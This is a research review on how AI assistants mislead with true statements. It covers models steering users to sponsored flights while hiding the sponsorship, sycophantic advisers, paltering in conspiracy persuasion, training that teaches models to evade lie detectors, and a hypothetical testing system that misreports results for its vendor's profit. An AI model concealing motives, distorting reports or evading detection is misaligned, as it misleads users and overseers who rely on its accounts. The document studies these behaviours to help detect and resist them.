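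Hedging can make users assume that an AI assistant knows less. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional search engine based on a language model. When its answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

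"I'm not sure" describes the speaker, while "it's not clear" could mean that nobody knows. People seem willing to treat a machine's first-person hedge as information about what the machine knows. If they get used to such hedges, they may also draw conclusions when one is missing. For example, if an AI system normally adds "based on the results so far", a manager has more reason to take a plain "some of the tests passed" as a report on all forty tests.

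### Trust and flattery

Users might also suspect that an AI system shapes its answers to please them, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would divide £97 between themselves and a malaria charity if they won it in a lottery. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told participants what kind of adviser they had. The analysis included 572 people, counting the human advisers.

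People rated the AI advisers as much more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human ones, but also as more sycophantic. Transcripts supported the rating for sycophancy, since 87 per cent of AI advisers endorsed what the person was inclined to do, compared with 47 per cent of human advisers. But average donations did not differ reliably between people who had AI advice (£25.80), human advice (£28.30) and no advice (£30.40).

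Neither AI nor human advice made a reliable difference to donations, so the donations don't show that people saw through the AI. When advisers suggested an amount, the average was about £36 for both AI and human advisers, so people advised by the AI had little reason to donate differently from those advised by a human. The AI advisers' higher trust ratings may partly reflect greater effort, as they wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, against 65 for the humans, and gave facts and reasons more often.

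People trusted an adviser they rated as sycophantic, but they may not have suspected flattery, because the questionnaire measured sycophancy by asking whether the adviser had agreed with them and reassured them. With both kinds of adviser, people who gave higher sycophancy ratings tended to consider the adviser less manipulative. This is only a correlation, and people may think well of anyone who agrees with them, but it suggests that agreement doesn't usually make people wonder about an adviser's motives.

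When an eager-to-please assistant says "some", it resembles the tactful Denise, who said that "some people" hated a speech. If the manager hopes to ship today and the assistant reports that "some of the tests passed", she can trust the implication that not all did, because it would have told her if they had. But if it reports that "some of the tests failed", it may be softening the news that all of them failed. Maier and colleagues didn't study this kind of inference.

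### Whose motives?

A human assistant who wants an extra week also chooses the words of the report, but when an AI system writes it, the company that built the system may be the one that gains from a delay. Suppose the manager's testing system comes from a firm that charges by the day. When it reports that "some" tests passed, she may trust the inference "not all" more than she would from a colleague, because she thinks software has no ambitions and can't want a delay. But the firm would profit if its system tended to report "some" when every test had passed.

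In the experiments with ChatGPT, the drones and the charity, the developer had nothing to gain from the participants' decisions, so the results can't show whether users would trust a system less because of its developer's interests. That may depend on how people see the system. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that people interpret implicatures differently depending on whether they regard an AI as autonomous or as a tool.

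A user who regards an AI assistant as a tool can still infer "not all" if she thinks about the people who made it. Drivers conclude that the engine is fine when a warning light is off, without supposing that the light wants to inform them. They trust that engineers connected it to the right sensor and meant it to come on if something was wrong. Similarly, the manager could reason that the developers would have made the system report "all" if all forty tests had passed. She would then need to consider what the developers wanted as well as which results their system had received.

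## True but misleading answers from AI systems

Companies have begun to earn money from ads in AI assistants. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google extended desktop advertising to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, in May 2025. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026.

A company can label an advertisement that it shows beside an answer. But if the assistant recommends a sponsor's product within the answer, the user learns about the payment only if the assistant mentions it. A user who asks for a good flight will probably assume that the assistant chose one for her benefit. If it chose the flight because the airline pays commission, it has misled her without saying anything false.

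### A flight to Mumbai

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how 23 language models handle conflicts between a company's interests and the user's. It uses Grice's maxims to define seven situations in which an assistant could favour the company, for example by interrupting a purchase to suggest a sponsor's product or by not disclosing the sponsorship.

In most of the tests, the model played a travel assistant on a booking website. Its instructions named three sponsoring airlines and suggested favouring them. One version read, "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners." The model could offer two flights to Mumbai with similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700.

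When the user asked for a recommendation, 18 of the 23 models suggested the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent.

In another experiment, the user asked to book the cheaper flight by name, and many models brought up the sponsored one anyway. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about either flight's price, duration or stopovers, so any misleading impression had to come from what the models emphasised or left out. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, labelled the replies. Among replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, an average of 21 per cent left out its price and 65 per cent did not reveal the sponsorship. The researchers averaged each model's rates over the different kinds of user and prompt.

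| Model | Left out the price | Left out the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3% | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 24% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87% | 39% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0% | 37% |

Claude 4.5 Opus always gave the price but hardly ever revealed the sponsorship, though it almost never made the sponsored flight sound better than the one the user wanted. Grok 4.1 Fast revealed the sponsorship more often than most models, but it described the sponsored flight more favourably in 96 per cent of the replies that mentioned that flight. The researchers picked the sponsors at random, so the sponsored flight can't have been the better one nearly every time, even ignoring price.

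A user who hears the price can decide for herself whether the more expensive flight is worth it. Leaving out the sponsorship, as these replies did, hides a motive from users. Levine thinks that seeing a motive is one of the triggers that can make people suspicious.

An assistant can also steer a user by choosing what to ask her. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a simulated shopping test with 40 cases. The sponsored product was the best choice in 16 of them. A language model choosing for the shopper picked the sponsored product in 40 per cent of cases after neutral questions and in 70 per cent after questions designed to favour the sponsor. The slanted questions made the outcome worse in 12 cases and better in none. The shoppers and products were artificial, so the test can't show how real customers would respond.

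### Asking for a table

Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated the flight experiments in 2026 with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two OpenAI models from the original study. They then added a short request to the user's message for the assistant to first list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one.

| Addition to the user's message | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open-weight models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
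|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Make a comparison table, then pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% | 0% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |

The table may have contributed little. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight worked nearly as well without a table, and Maier, Sopa and colleagues did not test a table without that instruction. A user who asks for the cheapest flight leaves the assistant little to decide. A table might not protect a user as well if she wants the best flight overall and is willing to pay more for it.

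They also tried these requests only on recommendations, not on replies that leave out a price or a sponsorship. A table should help with prices if models give only true information, as they did in Wu and colleagues' test. It would reveal a sponsorship only if the user thought to ask for a column about payments.

The manager could use the same approach. Instead of asking how the tests went, she could ask for a table with one row for each of the forty tests and its result. The system could then no longer answer "some" without leaving out rows or entering false results. But she would need to know there were forty tests to notice if the table had only thirty rows.

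### Fabrication, omission and distortion

Tests of deception in AI often count false statements, but fewer distinguish these from true statements that mislead. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) starts from three categories: fabrication, which is producing false content; omission, which is failing to provide relevant true information, such as a caveat or a conflict of interest; and pragmatic distortion, which is making true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implicature. An assistant that says "some" tests passed when all forty did is engaging in pragmatic distortion.

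Luikham gave the model Llama-3.1-70B a fact and a reason to hide it, but no instruction to deceive. In one scenario, the model compiled safety logs for a factory where a guard failure had injured a worker, and reporting this would bring heavy fines. The user asked whether a guard failure had caused an injury. GPT-4.1 Mini scored the replies from 0 to 100 for each kind of deception. Omission averaged 49.7 and fabrication 6.2. These averages don't show what percentage of replies were deceptive. They also come from separate sets of scenarios, so the gap may partly reflect how tempting deception was in each set.

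Luikham had also planned to study pragmatic distortion, but dropped it because spontaneous examples were hard to produce. The model may seldom mislead in this way, but a yes-or-no question about an injury also leaves little room for a true but misleading answer. Asking for a summary of the week might have produced more examples.

*JANUS* (2026) describes a test of how goals affect what models communicate when they work from true facts. The test builds on psychological research into paltering, which is deliberately misleading people with true statements, and on findings that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers change how people interpret them.

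A narrow definition of deception makes replies easier to label but misses answers that are true but misleading. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) counted a reply as deceptive only if it directly contradicted the information given to the model. GPT-4o labelled the replies and agreed with human labels 91 per cent of the time. They found that training with a lie detector can make models honest or teach them to evade the detector, depending on the detector's accuracy and the training method.

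In one of their examples, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and its overall use has risen by 12 per cent. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. In the deceptive reply, the assistant says no and mentions the 12 per cent rise. If the assistant left out the "no" and reported only the rise, the officer might well conclude that nothing had gone wrong, but the reply would not count as deceptive under this definition. So if training reduced the number of contradicted replies, that result wouldn't show whether the model had become honest or had switched to evasive answers like this one.

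### What a judge has to decide

A judge can catch a false statement by comparing it with the facts, but to catch a misleading truth, the judge must also decide what a reader would conclude and which missing facts the speaker should have supplied. *ASSERT* (2026), which presents a method for auditing AI systems, defines a misleading omission as a selectively incomplete response that creates a "material false impression". The definition covers what a reply conveys by implicature as well as what it states, and it applies whether or not the system meant to mislead. Auditors still have to decide which impressions a reply creates and which of them matter.

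Language models used as judges can disagree widely about whether a reply conceals a sponsorship. Maier, Sopa and colleagues had three models label the same 1,000 replies. Each model labelled between 42 and 47 per cent of the replies as mentioning the sponsored flight. But GPT-4o and its smaller version labelled about a third of the replies as concealing the sponsorship, while the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b labelled only 5 per cent that way. Agreement between GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b was 0.14, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

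Details of the method can matter as much as the choice of judge. In an early version of the replication, the judge read the model's private reasoning along with its reply, and often counted the word "sponsoring" in the reasoning as disclosure to the user. The measured concealment rate was 3 per cent, although the published results had led the researchers to expect about 96 per cent.

Luikham checked the judge, GPT-4.1 Mini, by labelling 120 replies by hand. The two agreed on whether a reply was deceptive by omission in 82 per cent of cases. In some of the disagreements, the judge had penalised a reply for leaving out a detail that the user didn't need, a standard that would count against almost any short answer.

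The researchers also inferred what users would conclude instead of asking them. In the experiments with human speakers, people didn't all take "some" to mean "not all", and they drew that inference less often when they doubted the speaker. The same reply may therefore mislead one user and not another. Researchers could show the replies to people who know nothing about the sponsorship and ask why they think the assistant suggested that flight.

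### Aim, habit or brevity

A model might leave out a fact because doing so serves some aim, such as selling a ticket, or because of how it was trained. Cundy and Gleave point out that training on people's ratings rewards answers that look right to the raters, whether or not they are correct. If raters prefer confident answers, a model could learn to drop caveats without aiming to mislead anyone. A model may also leave out a fact simply to keep its answer short.

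In Wu and colleagues' results, brevity is a better explanation for some omissions than for others. They told the model to write out its reasoning first in half of the prompts, and to reply without adding anything else in the other half. GPT-4o left out the price in about a tenth of its replies with reasoning and in more than half without it. But Claude 4.5 Opus left out the sponsorship at least 95 per cent of the time under either instruction, so the request for a bare reply can't explain that omission. The model may have treated the website's instructions as confidential.

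The sponsored flight was always the more expensive one, so we can't tell whether a model left out that flight's price because it was higher or would have left out the price of any flight it added. Researchers could test this by sometimes making the added flight cheaper, or by removing the sponsorship.

Some evidence suggests that the models were following an instruction more than pursuing the company's profit. In the replication, Maier, Sopa and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo how much commission the website would earn. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 per cent changed how often it recommended the sponsored flight by at most 7 percentage points. On a $1,350 ticket, that increase raises the commission from $13.50 to $270, which should matter to anyone trying to make money for the website. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed the rate by at least 78 points.

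Wu and colleagues also told models whose interests to serve. When told to act only in the customer's interest, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 per cent of the time. The models don't seem to pursue either side's interest consistently. But both findings concern recommendations, and a model could leave out facts for different reasons.

A user can be misled whether an AI system leaves something out for brevity or to conceal it. A direct question, such as "Does this airline pay you?", could help to tell the two apart, as it could with a human assistant. But the customers in Wu and colleagues' experiments made only one request, so we don't know how the models would have answered such a question.

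### From instructed models to ordinary use

A company could instruct its own assistant to favour a sponsor, so the flight experiments show what can happen when one does, at least with models available by early 2026. They can't show how often companies give such instructions, or how often an assistant misleads people when nobody has asked it to favour anyone.

Tests that instruct a model to deceive show even less about ordinary use. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to several sets of test questions with and without an instruction to give a false answer. GPT-5 Nano labelled the replies using each model's reasoning and answer, and its labels closely matched those of human annotators.

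With the instruction, a model called GLM-4.7-Flash deceived in 93 per cent of its replies to a set of ethical dilemmas and in 90 per cent of its replies to a set of scenarios involving pressure or conflicting motives. Without the instruction, the rates were 1 per cent and 57 per cent. This large difference between the two sets could not be seen in the rates with the instruction, which were almost identical. The study did not count misleading truths separately from other deception.

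Luikham found a similar problem when trying to recognise deception from a model's internal activity. One classifier was trained on the model's activity at the end of a prompt that told it to be honest or to deceive, before it began to reply. This classifier distinguished deception from honesty with 89 per cent accuracy when applied to the model's replies in the spontaneous scenarios. But among classifiers designed to identify the kind of deception, those trained on instructed replies correctly identified only 39 per cent of spontaneous omissions, while those trained on spontaneous examples identified 92 per cent of instructed omissions. These figures come from a single model, but they suggest that instructed omissions may be a poor guide to spontaneous ones.

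Even the spontaneous scenarios gave the model a secret and a reason to keep it, while most requests to an assistant involve neither. To estimate how often assistants mislead people with true statements in ordinary use, researchers would need real conversations, along with the instructions and information the assistant had at the time. For example, if the manager's system often answered "some of the tests passed", researchers would need the test results to count how often it should have said "all".

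## Whether doubt protects users in conversations with AI

Distrust may keep a user from believing what an AI assistant falsely implies, but only if something prompts that distrust. Several experiments from 2026 gave people a reason to be wary of an AI system and measured how much it still influenced them. Most measured belief in false or one-sided claims. None tested whether people stop inferring "not all" from "some" when they doubt the system, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about implicature.

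### An adviser that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues ran four experiments for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Each participant first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, choosing between two answers and stating their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to say false things. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

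The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer in all four, a mixed adviser did so in two, and an unhelpful adviser never did. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. Some participants received feedback, meaning they learned the right answer after each conversation. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

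| Experiment | Feedback | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third (106 people) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third (97 people) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about, and the adviser was right about half the time. In the third, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so anyone who followed the adviser gave up a right answer. The adviser's four earlier correct answers had earned it enough trust that 67 per cent of participants did so.

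People who got feedback learned to distrust the unhelpful adviser, though in the first experiment most still followed it after seeing it get four questions wrong. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no reliable difference. The gap there between 48 and 38 per cent is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that people preferred the worse adviser.

The design also removed a clue that people might use in ordinary life, which is how often an adviser agrees with answers they are sure of. Every adviser agreed with the participant in two of the first four conversations, whatever its record, so people had to judge it by its arguments. In the second experiment, they rated the unhelpful adviser as wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both equally often. They also resisted false answers better than true ones during the early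 conversations. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

Even people who knew the adviser kept getting things wrong couldn't tell why. After the first experiment, they rated the unhelpful adviser 5.7 out of 7 for having made mistakes and 5.9 for having followed instructions to mislead. The manager would find it just as hard to tell whether her testing system had missed some results or was steering her.

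In the fourth experiment, 263 people received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, always with feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up with the adviser's answer 83 per cent of the time when the adviser was the AI and 65 per cent when it was a human. The AI had an advantage from the first conversation, before it had a track record. When the adviser disagreed with them in that conversation, 83 per cent of people adopted the AI's answer and 50 per cent adopted the human's.

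A good record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisers. By the last conversation, 90 per cent of people followed an AI that had always been right, and 55 per cent followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, which did not differ reliably. Human advisers often had to defend answers they didn't understand, and Jones and colleagues think their poor explanations may have cancelled the benefit of a good record.

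Participants in these experiments started with high trust in the AI and lost it mostly by learning about its errors. They were not paid for correct answers and might have been more careful if they had been. But the result fits the apple model, in which a listener learns little about a speaker's motives until he finds out what she left unsaid.

### When users can check for themselves

Users can sometimes check an AI's answers by looking at the source. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, asked 917 people questions about short online videos. Some participants had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant that had access to the videos. For one group, the assistant was accurate for two rounds and then gave plausible but false answers in the third.

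The researchers recorded whether each person had watched the part of the video that contained the answer. For videos of one to five minutes, the published figures give roughly these rates of correct answers:

| | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 86% | 50% |
| Accurate assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Deceptive assistant | 81% | 20% |

Watching the video protected people from most of the harm. But when the assistant turned deceptive, people answered about 60 per cent of the questions on these videos without watching the relevant part. After two rounds of good answers, they had no sign that anything had changed. Their confidence in their answers stayed at about 4.5 out of 5, so the false answers didn't make them noticeably uneasy.

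People chose whether to watch, and those who did may have been more careful in general. The table may therefore overstate how much watching would help someone who wouldn't normally do it.

Reading the test log would protect the manager less than watching the video protected these participants, because a misleading "some" would still match the log. She would also have to count the passes.

### Noticing a sales pitch

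Shoppers know that sellers want to sell, which gives them a reason to doubt. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book, which they expected to receive. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books first, and others talked to a chatbot based on one of five leading models.

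Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who reported no bias.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
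| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Fewer than one person in four noticed any bias in the chatbot that openly pushed sponsored books. Those who did notice were usually right about which books it had favoured. The low scores therefore come mainly from people who never became suspicious, as Levine's theory would predict if the chatbot's enthusiasm didn't trigger suspicion.

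The warning and labels made little difference to what people chose, and the drop from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw which books had sponsors without realising that the chatbot's arguments were part of the promotion.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Tang and others in which 179 people often failed to recognise personalised advertisements in a chatbot's answers, and sometimes preferred the answers that didn't disclose them.

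The chatbot rarely invented facts, though it did exaggerate the merits of sponsored books. But people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had attached caveats to the other books or described them briefly and without enthusiasm. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't control which methods the chatbot used.

A flat description can mislead like faint praise, by suggesting that there is nothing better to say about the book. A reader who suspected the chatbot of favouring other books would have no grounds to infer this. But Salvi and colleagues didn't ask what people inferred from the short descriptions, so we don't know whether the few who noticed the bias discounted those descriptions.

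Choosing a sponsored book was also not necessarily a mistake. People who had talked to the persuasive chatbot were about as willing as the others to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. When they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept it fell by only about 5 percentage points.

### Persuasion with accurate claims

To study how their advisers persuaded people, Jones and colleagues had a language model label the conversations and compared its labels with those of human judges. The AI advisers made false statements in 51 per cent of conversations and misleading ones, which were technically true but pointed to the wrong answer, in 37 per cent. For human advisers the figures were 49 and 25 per cent. But only 51 of the 3,563 conversations contained a misleading statement and no false one. Advisers who were free to lie hardly ever relied on misleading truths alone, so these experiments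 can't show whether people would have resisted such truths.

The misleading statements were also the hardest to identify. Agreement between two human judges was 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.48 to 0.86 for the other categories. If researchers who know the right answer and have the transcript often disagree about what is misleading, users can hardly be expected to spot it during a conversation.

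Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, came closer to testing whether AI can mislead people with true statements. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to GPT-4o, which argued for or against the theory. Without restrictions on what the model could say, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points. In a separate experiment with 818 people, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and belief rose by 4.55 points.

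Part of this reduction came from the model rather than the listeners. In about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, the model failed to do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, so it must have risen by roughly 8 points in the rest for the average to be 4.55. Accurate claims thus kept about two thirds of their persuasive effect when the model did try to persuade.

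Even with the instruction, an automated fact-check rated 5.9 per cent of the model's claims supporting the theories as false, down from 22.8 per cent without it. But belief still rose by about 5 points in the most accurate quarter of the conversations with the instruction. Costello and colleagues conclude that the model was paltering, by stressing suggestive facts or leaving out context. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the four newer models they tested were allowed to invent evidence.

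Political persuasion doesn't seem to depend on falsehoods either. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found no sign that making more inaccurate claims made chatbots more persuasive, after controlling for the total number of claims. Checking that each claim is true would not protect a user from a one-sided selection of claims.

### Warnings

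If people seldom become wary on their own, a warning might help. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In it, they explained that language models can make honest mistakes but can also have motives beyond informing people. They added that someone can prompt the models to persuade, and that the models may select facts to favour one side.

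Participants then talked to a model that tried to change their minds. In the first experiment GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy, and in the second Grok 4.5 discussed one of fifteen political questions. Across both experiments, people who had read a warning changed their views about 48 per cent less than those who hadn't (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 60 per cent).

The shifts were small. On a 100-point scale, the warning reduced them by 1.8 points in the first experiment and by a little over 3 in the second. The models argued against people's first answers unless those were near the middle of the scale, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time anyway. So the AI didn't cause all of the change that the 48 per cent is measured against.

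In the second experiment, one group also learned which side the model would argue for. This gave no additional protection, although the experiment could have missed a difference of two or three points. The result is surprising if people use a warning to correct for a known bias, because in the apple model a listener who knows which way the speaker leans can do much better than one who knows only that she leans. Perhaps the participants worked out the direction within a message or two, since a model's aim is obvious when it argues for denser housing. Users could not work out an assistant's aim in the same way from the statement "some of the tests passed".

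The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed. Its political questions mostly had reasonable arguments on both sides, and Orchinik and Rand note that warnings may work differently when the dispute is about facts.

Other recent studies also found that people resist more when they know a chatbot is trying to influence them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment run in Britain the week before a European Union rule began requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI. One group learned only that they were talking to an AI, and another learned that it intended to persuade them. Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion. Identifying the chatbot as an AI may tell people little they don't already know, since 94 per cent of those with an AI adviser in Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment had recognised it as one.

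In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an interface pointed out manipulative tactics during the conversation. People who saw these notes moved 3.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 15.3 points for people who didn't.

These results seem to conflict with those from the bookshop, where the labels failed. Salvi and colleagues' data are compatible with a reduction of up to about 12 percentage points, but even that would remove only about a third of the chatbot's advantage over neutral descriptions. The wording may explain the difference, since a "Sponsored" label describes a book, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning describes how the speaker chooses what to say. The tasks also differed, and someone choosing a novel has less reason to resist a suggestion than someone defending a political opinion.

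### From false claims to false implicatures

None of these experiments recorded whether a person drew an implicature and then gave it up. A warned participant who changes her mind less may have disbelieved the chatbot's facts, thought of counterarguments or stopped paying attention. Only some of these reactions would help the manager, who has no false fact to disbelieve.

Doubt might protect users better against misleading implicatures than against false claims. A user who doubts the inference from "some" to "not all" only has to fall back on the literal meaning of "some", whereas a user who doubts a false claim has to reject what the assistant plainly said, perhaps without knowing anything about the subject. In the card game, people relied less on implicatures from a truthful rival than from a helpful partner, although they didn't ignore them completely.

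But the manager would find it harder to get the kind of feedback that taught Jones and colleagues' participants to distrust their adviser. That feedback showed that the adviser's answer was wrong. Similar feedback on "some of the tests passed" would show that the statement was true, even if all forty tests had passed. To learn whether to trust the assistant, the manager would need feedback on what it could have said but didn't.

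Researchers could test whether doubt protects users by adapting an existing experiment. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 150 people took part in conversations with 28 messages from an assistant, ten of which the researchers had written to be manipulative. Participants could flag any message that seemed suspicious. A new version could replace those ten messages with true statements that have false implicatures, such as "some of the rooms have a sea view" about a hotel where they all do. Other messages would use "some" honestly. After the conversation, participants would say whether each hotel might have a sea view from every room. Their flags would show whether they noticed anything suspicious, and their answers about the honest messages would show whether doubt had stopped them from drawing correct inferences.

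### The cost of distrusting every answer

Suppose the manager's system reports "some of the tests passed" on twenty days, and on eighteen of them at least one test had failed. If she never infers "not all" from the report, she avoids two false beliefs but misses eighteen true ones. She may then release software with faults the tests had caught, because she didn't infer from an honest report that any tests had failed.

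Møller and colleagues' figures show roughly how much people lose by ignoring an honest assistant. Among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of a longer video, about 50 per cent of answers were correct without an assistant, 85 per cent with an accurate one and 20 per cent with a deceptive one. On these numbers, someone who isn't going to watch would get more answers right by using the assistant, unless the chance that it is deceptive exceeds about 54 per cent. This treats all errors as equally serious. If a false answer from the assistant did more harm than a wrong guess, a lower chance of deception would justify ignoring it.

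Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI less before the conversation changed their beliefs less, whether the AI argued for a conspiracy theory or against it. This is a correlation, and other differences between trusting and distrustful people may explain it.

A warning could have the same drawback. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, and take this as a sign that the protection was at least partly specific to persuasion. But in Jones and colleagues' experiments, people's ratings of an adviser often didn't match how far they relied on it. A better test would be to give the same warning to people about to talk to an accurate and balanced assistant, which neither of Orchinik and Rand's experiments did.

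If a warning halved the effect of GPT-4o's arguments in both directions, people's belief in a conspiracy theory would rise about 6 points less when the model promoted it and fall about 6 points less when the model argued against it. Restricting the model to accurate claims, by contrast, reduced the effect of promoting a theory from 11.9 to 4.55 points without reliably changing the effect of arguing against one, which went from 12.9 to 11.0. However, only the developer or the company running the assistant can impose that restriction, and they may gain from misleading the user.

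Users can doubt more selectively by checking what an answer implies instead of dismissing it. People who watched the videos did well with either assistant, and when it was honest they lost little except time. The manager can provisionally conclude "not all" and check the number of passes when a mistake would be serious, or ask for every result in a table, as Maier, Sopa and colleagues did with flights. If the system was honest, she still has the true inference, and if all forty tests passed, she finds out before she delays the release.
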